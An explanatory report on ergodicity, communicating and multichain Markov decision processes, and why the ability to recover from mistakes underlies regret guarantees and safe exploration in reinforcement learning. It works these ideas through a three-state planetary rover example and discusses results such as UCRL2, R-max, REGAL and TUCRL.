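# Ergodicity and reachability in Markov decision processes: why the ability to return matters for safe learning

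## What is a Markov decision process, and what does it mean to call one ergodic?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose responses are partly random. The model comes from 1950s operations research and is now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent has to try actions before it knows where they lead, and some will turn out badly. How much harm a bad action does depends largely on whether the agent can get back afterwards.

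Many authors assume that the environment is ergodic, by which they often mean that the agent can travel from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own from a crash, and a skier who drops into a valley without a lift has no way back up.

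Writers on MDPs use "ergodic" for properties of very different strength, so a theorem about "ergodic" MDPs may cover every environment in which the agent can return to states it has left, or only those in which it will return whatever it does. The word also has a separate statistical meaning, which concerns averages.

### States, actions and policies

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each state, transition probabilities and rewards. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). The probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" refers to. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may name one action per state or give each action a probability.

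This report uses one small example throughout. A planetary rover can be in one of three states, Base, Ridge or Crater. Crater is unsafe, and the operators require the rover never to enter it. At Base the rover can wait or go to Ridge. From Ridge it can walk back, which always gets it to Base, or hurry back, which puts it in Crater one time in twenty. The example has three versions, which differ in how hard Crater is to leave and how hard it is to avoid.

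| State and action | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, wait | Base 1 | Base 1 | Base 0.99, Crater 0.01 |
| Base, go | Ridge 1 | Ridge 1 | Ridge 0.99, Crater 0.01 |
| Ridge, walk | Base 1 | Base 1 | Base 0.99, Crater 0.01 |
| Ridge, hurry | Base 0.95, Crater 0.05 | Base 0.95, Crater 0.05 | Base 0.9405, Crater 0.0595 |
| Crater, climb | Crater 1 | Base 0.1, Crater 0.9 | Base 0.1, Crater 0.9 |

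In version A the climb never succeeds. In version B it succeeds with probability 0.1 per step, so the rover needs ten steps on average to get out. Version C adds a 0.01 chance of slipping into Crater before any action at Base or Ridge takes effect. The rover earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins at Base or Ridge and 0 for each step it begins in Crater.

Fixing a policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. If the policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, π) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a). *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) classifies MDPs by the chains their policies produce, using standard terms. A state is accessible from another if the chain has a positive probability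 of getting there in some number of steps. A set of states is closed if the chain cannot leave it. A closed set whose states are all accessible from one another is a recurrent class.

A state is recurrent if a chain that starts there is certain to return, and transient if the probability of return is below one. After each return the chain is in the same position as at the start, so it comes back to a recurrent state infinitely often and to a transient state only finitely many times. Aldridge shows in *Section 9 Recurrence and transience* of his lecture notes on Markov chains that in a finite chain every state that belongs to no recurrent class is transient. An absorbing state, which the chain never leaves once it enters, is a recurrent class with one member.

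Under the policy "go, hurry" in version A, the rover survives each round trip with probability 0.95, so it completes ten trips with a probability of about 60% and a hundred with a probability of about 0.6%. Base and Ridge are transient under this policy, and Crater is absorbing. Under "go, walk" in the same MDP, Base and Ridge are recurrent, and a rover that starts at Base never reaches Crater. Whether a state is recurrent therefore depends on the policy. A trap is a state or set of states that no policy can leave, such as Crater in version A. Base is absorbing under a policy of waiting there, but it is not a trap, because the rover could go.

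### Some policy, one policy, every policy

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if, for every pair of states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other. The policy may differ from pair to pair. Informally, they say that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The less ambiguous name for such an MDP is *communicating*.

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls a Markov decision process ergodic if there is at least one policy under which the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability one. He calls this the weakest definition and says that other authors often require the same of every policy.

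That much stronger condition is still in use. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, take their definition from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs, which requires all the states to form one recurrent class under every deterministic policy. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses both "recurrent" and "ergodic" for this property. An unambiguous name for it is *ergodic under every policy*. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) and *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) also require aperiodicity, a condition on timing that matters less than it may seem to.

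*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) distinguishes communicating MDPs, where some policy leads from any state to any other, from MDPs that are ergodic under every policy, where all policies do. In the ergodic case, an agent returns to every state even if it chooses the worst actions, including states its operators would rather it avoided.

An MDP is unichain if every policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. It is multichain if some policy has two or more recurrent classes, so that the agent may end up in one of several regions and stay there. (Dewanto and Gallagher warn that many authors use "multichain" loosely for any MDP, which is why some papers list communicating MDPs as a special case of multichain ones.) An MDP is weakly communicating if it consists of one closed set of mutually reachable states plus some states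 that are transient under every policy. For example, a landing site that the rover must leave on its first step and can never revisit is transient under every policy, so no choice could have prevented its irreversible loss.

Version A is multichain. If the rover's policy is to wait whenever it is at Base, then Base and Crater are separate absorbing states, and where the rover ends up depends on where it started and on luck. Version A is not even weakly communicating, because Base is recurrent under some policies but unreachable from Crater. Yu and Heidt (2026) explain in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that a later policy can correct a poor decision in communicating and weakly communicating MDPs, but that in other MDPs one decision may permanently confine the agent to an inferior region. Their example is a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again. They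 regard essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions as a problem of this kind.

Version B is communicating, because the rover can go from Base to Ridge, from Ridge to Crater by hurrying often enough, and from Crater back to Base by climbing. It is not ergodic under every policy, since a rover that waits at Base visits neither Ridge nor Crater. Version B is also unichain, but only because climbing is the only action in Crater. If the rover could also sit still there, the policy "wait at Base, sit still in Crater" would have two recurrent classes, because it would keep the rover in either state even though other actions would let it leave. The MDP would then be both communicating and multichain, a combination that Dewanto and Gallagher expressly allow.

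In version C, no policy avoids Crater. Each step outside it has at least a 0.01 probability of ending there, so even a rover that only waits slips in after 100 steps on average. It then takes ten steps to climb out, so in the long run it spends one eleventh of its time in Crater, the smallest share possible under any policy. Version C is unichain, and Crater belongs to the recurrent class of every policy. However, version C does not meet the strong definition of ergodicity, because a rover that only waits never visits Ridge. If the climb sometimes ended on Ridge, every policy would keep visiting all three states and the strong definition would hold. In version B, the rover can meet the operators' hard constraint that it never enter Crater by waiting or walking, but in version C no policy can meet it.

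### Why random actions are enough

"Communicating" requires a positive probability of getting from one state to another, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's condition requires a probability of one. These requirements differ for a single pair of states. For example, if hurrying were the only action at Ridge in version A, a rover at Ridge would reach Base with probability 0.95 under any policy. But if every state in a finite MDP can be reached from every other with positive probability, then every state can be reached from every other with probability one. The uniformly random policy, which picks each available action with equal probability, achieves this for all pairs.

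Let the MDP have n states and at most m actions in any state, and let q be the smallest nonzero transition probability. Let s and s′ be any two states.

1. Since the MDP is communicating, some policy makes s′ accessible from s. There is therefore a path from s to s′ along which every transition has positive probability under a suitable action. Cutting out loops leaves at most n − 1 steps.
2. At each step of the path, the random policy picks the suitable action with probability at least 1/m, and the right transition then follows with probability at least q. The agent completes the whole path with probability at least ε = (q/m)ⁿ⁻¹. So s′ is accessible from s under the random policy. The same holds for every other pair, which makes the chain *irreducible*: all its states form one recurrent class.
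3. The bound ε holds from every starting state. An agent that has not reached s′ within n − 1 steps is in some other state, and from there it has a chance of at least ε of arriving within the next n − 1. The probability of missing s′ in k such blocks in a row is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The agent reaches s′ with probability one, after at most (n − 1)/ε steps on average.

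The random policy therefore visits every state infinitely often, which is Hutter's condition. Conversely, if some policy keeps visiting every state, it must pass from each state to every other state, so the MDP is communicating. In finite MDPs, Moldovan and Abbeel's definition and Hutter's therefore cover the same environments. Both differ from definitions that require ergodicity under every policy.

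Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding lemma for communicating MDPs with limits on cost. Their algorithm takes random actions whenever no policy satisfies the limits under its current model of the environment. They also point out that an arbitrary policy in the same MDP may take infinitely long to reach some state. An agent can follow the random policy without knowing the transition probabilities, so even if it is unsure which of several communicating MDPs it is in, it can return home by acting at random for long enough.

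"Long enough" may be very long. In version B, n is 3, m is 2 and q is 0.05, so ε is 0.000625 and the guarantee is 3,200 steps. The true average from Base to Crater is 120 steps under random actions and 40 under "go, hurry", the quickest policy. The diameter is the quickest policy's average time between two states, for the pair where that time is longest. It appears in the bounds on a learner's regret, which is the reward it loses while learning. The guaranteed number of steps grows exponentially with the number of states. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens on the way, and a randomly acting rover in version B will fall into Crater repeatedly.

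Whether the number of states is finite also matters. Aldridge describes George Pólya's 1921 result about random walks on an infinite grid. In one or two dimensions, the walker is certain to return to its starting point, but in three or more it has a positive chance of never returning, even though a path back always exists.

### Where timing enters

The period of a state is the largest number d such that the chain can return to the state only after multiples of d steps. A state with period 1 is called aperiodic. Under "go, walk" in version B, the rover is at Base at every even step and on Ridge at every odd one, so both states have period 2. This chain is not ergodic by the definition in the two 2026 papers on average-reward learning, even though the rover returns to Base every second step.

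Aperiodicity affects whether the probability of being in a given state converges to a limit. *Section 11 Long-term behaviour of Markov chains*, from the same lecture notes, gives the example of a two-state chain that swaps at every step. The probability of being in the first state alternates between two values unless the starting state is chosen by a fair coin toss, so the theorem on limiting probabilities doesn't apply. The theorem on long-run proportions of time still holds, and the chain spends half its time in each state. Authors who need the probabilities to be near their limits at a particular late step have reason to assume aperiodicity, but it makes no difference to the ability to return or to anything proved above about the random policy. It is also an easy condition to meet, since an irreducible chain is aperiodic if it sometimes stays put in even one state.

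### Averages over time and over runs

In the statistical sense, "ergodic" describes the rewards collected under a fixed policy. We can average the rewards of one agent over a very long time, or average the rewards of very many copies of the agent at one particular step. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if the two averages agree with probability one. Their strict definition requires this at every step from the first onwards. Their weaker, asymptotic definition requires it only in the limit, as the step at which the copies are averaged goes to infinity.

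Reinforcement learning usually maximises an expected value, which is an average over runs. Baumann and colleagues illustrate the danger of maximising this average with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route yields about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, so a comparison of single trips favours the direct route. But a robot that keeps taking the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, after 99 deliveries on average, while one that takes the safe route keeps earning points.

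The rover in version A behaves the same way. Under "go, hurry" from Base, the expected reward is 1 at the first step, about 0.6 after ten round trips and still above zero after a hundred. But almost every run ends in Crater, so its long-run average reward is 0. The rewards fail the strict definition but meet the asymptotic one, because the expected reward also eventually falls to 0. This agrees with a theorem in the review that a chain with a single recurrent class and no periodicity always gives asymptotically ergodic rewards.

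For a failure of both definitions, let the rover start on Ridge, hurry once and then wait at Base for ever. In 95% of runs it earns 1 at every step. In the other 5% it earns 1 once and then nothing. The average over runs is 0.95 at every step after the first, however long one waits, and no individual rover has a long-run average of 0.95. In version B, by contrast, a rover that follows "go, hurry" spends a fifth of its time in Crater, and its long-run average is 0.8 in almost every run. The average over runs approaches 0.8 too. (Even here the strict definition fails for a rover that starts at Base, since its first reward is certain to be 1. It would hold if the starting state were itself random, with the chain's long-run proportions as probabilities.)

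The two averages can also differ without traps. Baumann and colleagues' main example in their review is a gamble in which a player stakes everything on a fair coin each round and either gains 50% or loses 40%. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together leave the player with 90% of the original stake, and all ten of their randomly selected simulated players ended up with close to nothing. The game has no absorbing states, and the averages differ because gains and losses multiply.

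Agreement between the averages does not show that an agent can recover, and disagreement does not show that it can't. In version A, "go, hurry" passes the asymptotic test because every rover is eventually lost, which makes the averages agree. In the version of B where the rover may sit still in Crater, the policy "hurry, then wait at Base or sit still in Crater", started on Ridge, fails both tests exactly as in version A, even though the rover could take the way out of Crater at any step. The statistical property describes the policy the agent is following, whereas whether an MDP is communicating depends on the policies the agent could follow, including ones it has not tried.

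## Why do learning guarantees assume that every mistake can be recovered from?

An agent that knows the transition probabilities of its MDP can work out in advance which actions it could never undo, but a learner has to discover those probabilities by acting. A proof that the learner will do well must therefore rule out the possibility that a single uninformed action ruins everything after it, usually by assuming that the MDP is communicating.

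### Regret and the diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, judge a learner by the reward it loses while it is learning. Let ρ* be the highest long-run average reward that any policy can earn, and let r₁, …, r_T be the rewards the learner collects in its first T steps. Its regret is

Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

In a communicating MDP, ρ* does not depend on the starting state, because a policy can always reach the best region first, and the steps spent getting there do not affect an average over unlimited time. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks to zero, and the learner's long-run average reward matches what it would have earned had it known the MDP from the start. Regret that grows in proportion to T leaves an average loss per step that does not shrink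 to zero.

The same authors introduced the diameter to describe how hard it is to get around in an MDP:

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of [ min over policies π of the expected number of steps from s to s′ under π ].

In version B of the rover example, the quickest journey from Base to Crater takes 40 steps on average, because each two-step round trip of going and hurrying has a one in twenty chance of ending in Crater. The journey out of Crater averages only ten steps, so the journey in determines the diameter, which is 40. In version A, no policy leads out of Crater, so the diameter is infinite. The table adds two variants of version B in which hurrying is safer.

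| Version | Base to Crater | Crater to Base | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | never | infinite |
| B | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| B, but hurrying slips one time in 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 2,000 |
| B, but hurrying never slips | never | 10 | infinite |
| C | about 29 | 10 | about 29 |

A finite diameter thus requires that the learner can get into bad states as well as out of them. Version C, where no policy can avoid Crater, has the smallest diameter. Making the rover's hurried walk safer increases the diameter, and making it perfectly safe makes the diameter infinite, just as making Crater a trap would. This happens because the diameter doesn't depend on rewards. The learner does not know at the start that Crater is worthless. The best rewards in the MDP could be there, so it has to be able to go and check.

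### Optimism under uncertainty

Many learning algorithms with guarantees follow a principle called optimism under uncertainty: the learner acts as if whatever it knows little about were as good as it could possibly be. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave a simple version. (They wrote it for games against an opponent; an MDP is the case in which the opponent has only one move.)

1. The learner keeps a model of the MDP with one fictitious extra state, which pays the maximum reward for ever. At first, every action in every state of the model leads there.
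2. The learner computes the best policy for this model over a fixed number of steps and follows it.
3. Once it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it replaces the fictitious transition with the frequencies it has observed, and computes a new policy.

If the policy from step 2 is not close to optimal in the real MDP, it soon leads the learner to an unfamiliar part of the MDP. There are only finitely many such parts, so the learner reaches a near-optimal average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the MDP and in the time the best policy takes to approach its long-run average reward.

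"Often enough" can mean a very large number of times. R-max requires at least (4NτR/ε)³ trials of each action in each state, where N is the number of states, R is the maximum reward, ε is the tolerated error and τ is the number of steps the best policy needs to come within ε of its average. In version B with ε = 0.1, τ is 100, and the formula gives about 1.7 trillion trials. The threshold is this high because it is set for a worst-case proof, and a practical version could use a far lower one. But even with a threshold of 20 hurried walks, the rover would fall into Crater once on average.

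Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic by degrees. After n trials of an action, the observed frequencies are very likely to lie within a distance of the true probabilities that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At the start of each episode UCRL2 considers every MDP that fits the data to within these margins, picks the one with the highest attainable average reward, and follows the best policy for it. The episode ends when the learner has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all the time before it. In an MDP with S states, A actions per state and diameter D, with probability at least 1 − δ,

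Regret(T) ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

This bound is sublinear in T, so the learner's average loss per step eventually approaches zero, but the bound again describes the worst case. For version B with δ = 0.05, it drops below T, the most the rover could lose, only after about 780 million steps.

The proof uses recoverability to limit how much reward the learner can lose by ending up in a worse state. Under the learner's optimistic model, the most reward it could collect in the next i steps differs by at most D between any two states. This is because it could travel from the worse state to the better one in at most D steps on average, losing at most one unit of reward per step, and then carry on as if it had started there. A wrong estimate of where an action leads therefore loses the learner at most the size of the error times D. The errors shrink like 1/√n after n visits to a state-action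 pair, and adding them up over all visits to all S × A pairs gives the square root in the bound. Without a route from the worse state to the better one, the difference between them would grow with i, and a tiny error in one probability could lose the learner any amount of reward.

No algorithm can avoid regret that grows with the diameter in the worst case. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any learner, and any sufficiently large S, A, D and T, there is an MDP of that size and diameter in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). Later algorithms match this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. A learner that tries inferior actions may land in a bad part of the MDP and need up to D steps to get out. For this reason, Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds.

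### Heaven or Hell

The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows what goes wrong when the diameter is infinite. The learner begins at Start, which gives no reward, and must choose action 1 or action 2. One action leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step for ever, and the other leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. The problem has two versions of this MDP, one in which action 1 leads to Heaven and one in which action 2 does.

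1. Before its first action the learner has seen only Start, which looks the same in both MDPs. It therefore chooses action 1 with the same probability p in both.
2. Over T steps the best policy earns T − 1 in either MDP. In the first, the learner goes to Hell with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)(T − 1). In the second, its expected loss is p(T − 1).
3. The two losses add up to T − 1. At least one of them is therefore (T − 1)/2 or more.

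Whatever the learner does, its loss in the worse of the two MDPs grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both. More memory or computing power would not help, because the learner finds out everything there is to know on its second step, when it can no longer use that information.

Waiting at Start doesn't help either. Suppose a third action keeps the learner there and pays ½, but gives no information about the other two actions. At every step, the learner's expected rewards in the two MDPs then add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them its expected total is no more than T/2, while the best policy still earns T − 1.

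A trap that catches the learner only some of the time leaves it limited room to learn. To be 95% confident that hurrying carries a risk below one in twenty, a rover in version A needs 59 safe returns in a row. The risk is in fact one in twenty, so a rover that attempts this test has about a 95% chance of falling in before it finishes, and only a fall would prove the action dangerous.

Brafman and Tennenholtz describe the same obstacle. A learner may start in a state where every action but one leads somewhere very poor. Without prior knowledge, it has to compare the actions to find the good one, so it can learn to behave well only in states that it can visit many times. They suggest considering only sets of states in which it is not too hard to get from any state to any other, but the formal condition they then cite, ergodicity under every policy, is much stronger.

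### Communicating environments

Plaut and colleagues sort the existing guarantees by how they avoid the Heaven or Hell problem. By far the most common way is to assume that the learner can make up for any error by doing well enough afterwards. The most direct form of this assumption is that the MDP is communicating. If Hell had an exit back to Start that worked one time in ten, a learner that first chose wrongly would lose about a dozen steps and would then know which choice was right.

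Hutter proved an early general result of this kind. He calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward converges to the optimum in every one of them, even though the agent isn't told which one it is in. No such policy exists for some classes, including the pair of mirrored MDPs above. One does exist for the class of ergodic MDPs, where Hutter uses "ergodic" in a weak sense equivalent to "communicating". His proof uses the fact that random actions eventually reach every state in these MDPs. An agent with a lifespan of m steps acts at random for the first k steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√k, and the random phase takes up a fraction k/m of the lifespan. With k = m^(2/3), both are of order m^(−1/3), which goes to zero as the lifespan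 grows.

For a rover with a lifespan of a million steps, the random phase lasts 10,000 steps. In version B, the rover falls into Crater about 77 times during this phase and loses about 770 units of reward, which hardly matters over a million steps. In version A, the same procedure leads the rover into Crater after 120 steps on average, and it loses all reward after that.

Hutter also considers a Bayesian agent, which gives each environment in the class a prior weight and maximises its expected reward under the weighted mixture. He shows that this agent is self-optimizing whenever the class admits any self-optimizing policy. A class with traps like those in Heaven or Hell admits none, so the Bayesian agent fails there too. A prior can make the correct first choice more likely, but an agent that is right to be 90% sure which action leads to Heaven still loses a tenth of the reward on average,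 which is proportional to T.

An environment does not have to be communicating to be forgiving. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, locate the difficulty of active learning in traps and observe that recovering the exact state is more than a learner needs, since it is enough to recover the level of reward. If a rover slides down a one-way slope from one plateau to another that is just as good, it can never go back and has lost nothing. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy still attains the best long-run average. (Strictly, they use the upper limit of the average, which may keep fluctuating.)

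Recoverability alone guarantees only that a suitable learner comes close to the best average reward infinitely often. To stay close, the learner must also be able to recover quickly. Ryabko and Hutter require that the reward lost through k bad steps, including reward lost during recovery, grow more slowly than k. They call such environments value-stable. Speed matters because a learner that is never sure which environment it is in must keep experimenting. If each experiment lost reward in proportion to the time already elapsed, the average would never settle. They prove that a self-optimizing policy exists for any countable class of value-stable environments, and they note that ergodic MDPs are value-stable.

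### Resets, and a more lenient standard

With periodic resets, the learner can recover from mistakes even if none of its own actions lead back. If someone returns it to Start every H steps, it can try action 1 in the first episode, learn where it leads, and choose correctly from then on. Its total loss is at most H − 1, however long it runs. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, mention earlier work by Fiechter that gave the learner a "reset" button it could press at any time, and they say this makes the learning problem easier. That is true if such a button exists and works from the Hell state.

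A less obvious way around the problem is to change what counts as an error. Regret as defined above compares the learner with a policy that acts well from the beginning and so visits better states. Some authors instead compare the learner with the best it could still do from each state it has reached. Jaksch and colleagues point out that the two measures can differ widely.

In Heaven or Hell, the difference is as large as possible. If the learner discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, an endless stream of rewards of 1 starting at the next step is worth 99. A learner that goes to Hell therefore incurs a regret of 99 for its choice at Start. From then on, the best value still attainable is 0 and the learner attains it, so its regret at every later step is zero. Its total regret stays at 99 however long it runs, which is sublinear, so the learner that enters Hell counts as successful,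 as Plaut and colleagues put it.

Asymptotic optimality has the same consequence, because it requires only that the value of the learner's policy approach the optimal value from the learner's current position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) acknowledges that an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would still be optimal by this definition, because every policy is equally good there.

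Kearns and Singh adopted a standard of this type for discounted rewards. They write that a learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes" when rewards count equally at all times, but that discounting gives the early steps a weight that nothing later can offset. They therefore ask only that the learner end up with a policy that is nearly optimal from its current state. For average rewards in multichain MDPs, they also offer the option of comparing the learner with what a policy would earn from its worst starting state, as Brafman and Tennenholtz do. In version A the worst starting state is Crater, where every policy earns 0, so a rover that has been lying in Crater since its first day meets the benchmark.

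There is a serious argument for such standards. Brafman and Tennenholtz maintain that theirs is the only reasonable choice, because nobody can expect an uninformed learner to guess its first action correctly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches a similar view for environments of any kind. Sublinear regret is impossible in general, whereas asymptotic optimality is attainable and does not depend on the choice of a prior. In recoverable environments, a learner that is asymptotically optimal on average also has sublinear regret. The Heaven or Hell proof supports this reasoning, because without further help no learner could meet a standard that held it responsible for its first action. Plaut and colleagues propose to supply that help through a mentor whom the learner can ask before acting. But the lenient standard allows any number of irreversible errors, so meeting it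 is no evidence that a learner is safe.

### States that cannot be reached

The diameter is also infinite when a state is merely unreachable, as in the variant of version B where hurrying never slips. That rover is in no danger, yet UCRL2's bound does not apply to it. Two lines of work address this problem.

*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) replaces the diameter with a quantity that depends on rewards. The bias of a state is, roughly, the head start in total reward that an agent following the best policy gets from starting there. The span is the difference in bias between the best and worst starting states. In version B, a rover that starts in Crater misses ten steps' worth of reward on average, so the span is 10. It stays at 10 when hurrying slips one time in 1,000 and when it never slips, while the diameter goes from 40 to 2,000 to infinity. In version C the span is about 9. With rewards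 between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter, for the reason given in the discussion of UCRL2 above. The span measures how much reward the agent loses in recovering from the worst state, which is closer to what matters than how long it takes to reach that state.

Their algorithm, REGAL, looks for a plausible MDP that combines a high average reward with a small span, and its regret is of the order of span × S√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers weakly communicating MDPs, which may contain states that are transient under every policy. But the tuning that achieves this bound depends on information the learner does not yet have. A second version needs an upper limit on the span in advance. A third was meant to work without that limit, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report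 a major flaw in its proof.

Bartlett and Tewari write that regret guarantees are impossible for general MDPs, since the agent may end up in a trap, a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. A weakly communicating MDP may contain transient states, but these do not cause this problem because the best long-run average reward is the same from every state.

Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, needs no prior knowledge of the span. They studied state spaces that contain impossible configurations, which designers often include for convenience. In a standard taxi problem, where the state combines the positions of the taxi and the passenger with the destination, 100 of the 500 states cannot be reached from any starting configuration. An optimistic learner such as UCRL2 assumes that these unseen states give the maximum reward and keeps trying to reach them. In Fruit and colleagues' experiments,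 the regret of this type of algorithm grew linearly on the taxi problem until they removed the 100 states.

TUCRL gives up on unseen states, though never permanently. By step t, if the learner has taken an action in some state more than about √(t/SA) times and it has never led anywhere new, TUCRL treats such a transition as impossible. The threshold rises with time, so the learner reconsiders its verdict at longer and longer intervals. Up to logarithmic factors the regret is of the order of

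D_C · √(Γ_C · S_C · A · T) + D_C² · S³ · A.

The subscript C refers to the communicating part of the MDP, which has diameter D_C and S_C states, and in which a single action can lead to at most Γ_C states. The second term covers an initial phase in which regret may grow linearly.

The abstract describes TUCRL as efficient in "any finite Markov Decision Process", including multichain ones, but the guarantee is considerably narrower because it assumes that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach from there. In the variant of version B where hurrying never slips, a rover at Base meets this condition, because it can reach only Base and Ridge. In version A it fails the condition, because it can reach Crater and cannot come back. TUCRL therefore allows for regions that the learner can never enter, and for traps only within them. The impossibility proof does not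 conflict with this guarantee, because its learner can reach both Heaven and Hell from Start and cannot return from either.

Even harmless unreachable states make learning harder. In a communicating MDP, UCRL2's regret eventually grows only like log T. Fruit and colleagues prove that when the diameter may be infinite and the learner has no prior knowledge of the span, no algorithm can have logarithmic regret unless it first suffers linear regret for a number of steps exponential in the parameters of the MDP. In their example, an action may open a passage to a better state with some small probability ε, or ε may be zero. The learner can't tell a very small ε from zero. To find the passage reasonably soon whenever it exists, the learner has to keep trying the action to allow for ever smaller values of ε. If the passage does not exist, the regret from these attempts grows faster than any power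 of log T.

### The assumption in recent work

Researchers still assume communicating MDPs in the most advanced theory. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, calls the assumption "fairly standard" and lists nine papers from 2009 to 2025 that make it. The learner in this setting runs forever without resets. Boone gives an algorithm whose expected regret is K(M) log T plus slower-growing terms, where K(M) is the smallest constant possible for the MDP M among algorithms that do reasonably well in every MDP of the class. Earlier proofs of this kind of optimality needed the stronger assumption that the MDP is ergodic under every policy.

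Boone's result also implies that even an optimal learner must keep exploring whenever K(M) is positive. Regret in this setting grows only when the learner takes inferior actions, so the expected number of such actions increases without limit, although they become ever rarer. In a communicating MDP, the average loss per step from these actions is small and shrinks over time. But if one of them were as risky as hurrying in version A, the learner would survive n attempts at it with probability 0.95ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, however far apart the attempts are.

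## If every state can be reached, must the unsafe ones be visited?

Most guarantees for learning require that the agent can reach every state, including unsafe ones, but operators who declare a state unsafe want the agent never to enter it. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) argue in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* that the two are incompatible when safety is a hard constraint, meaning one that must hold at every step of every run. They describe ergodicity as the property that an agent could eventually visit any state from any other, and they argue that an agent that can visit unsafe states from every other state cannot satisfy a hard constraint.

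The answer depends on what "can" means. If it means that some policy reaches each state, another policy may still avoid the unsafe ones. Version B of the rover example is communicating, so it fits their description of ergodicity, yet the rover can meet the constraint by waiting at Base.

The claim becomes true under the stronger condition that, from every safe state, every policy has a positive probability of reaching an unsafe state. In a finite MDP, the agent then eventually enters an unsafe state with probability one, whatever it does.

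### From some risk to certainty

Let U be the set of unsafe states, n the number of safe states and q the smallest nonzero transition probability.

1. Mark every state in U. Then mark each safe state in which every action has a positive probability of leading to a marked state. Repeat this until a round adds nothing new. At most n rounds can add a state.
2. Suppose some safe states are still unmarked at the end. Each of them must have an action that leads only to unmarked states, because otherwise another round would have marked it. An agent that started in one of them and always took such actions would never enter U. The condition rules this out, so the procedure marks every safe state.
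3. In a state marked in round j, every action has a probability of at least q of leading to a state marked earlier. From any safe state, the agent therefore enters U within n steps with a probability of at least qⁿ. This holds even if its policy uses memory or random choices.
4. As in the proof that random actions reach every state, the probability of avoiding U therefore shrinks to zero: after k blocks of n steps it is at most (1 − qⁿ)ᵏ.

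In version C, the procedure marks Base and Ridge in the first round, because every action there carries a risk of at least 0.01. The rover's probability of avoiding Crater for t steps is therefore at most 0.99ᵗ, and a rover that waits at Base achieves this bound. It survives 100 steps with probability about 0.37, and 1,000 steps with probability about 1 in 23,000.

The condition has to hold from every safe state. If hurrying were the only action at Ridge in version A, no policy could meet the hard constraint from there, even though 95% of rovers would reach Base and could then wait there forever.

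The number of states also has to be finite. A rover that reaches new ground at every step might face a 1/4 risk of a fatal fall at the first step, 1/8 at the second, and half the previous risk at each later step. It could fall at any step, but it has a 58% chance of never falling. The proof fails here because there is no smallest transition probability.

If an MDP is ergodic under every policy and contains even one unsafe state, it meets the condition, so no agent in it can obey a hard constraint. The condition can also hold without this strong form of ergodicity, as in version C.

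### Linear MDPs

Shi and colleagues apply their claim to a whole class of models. In a linear MDP, a standard model for state spaces too large to list, the transition probabilities have the form

p(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′).

In a linear MDP, the learner knows the d features φ(s, a) of each state and action, but not the weights μ(s′). Shi and colleagues say that an agent in such an MDP could eventually reach any state from any other, so no algorithm can avoid the unsafe states.

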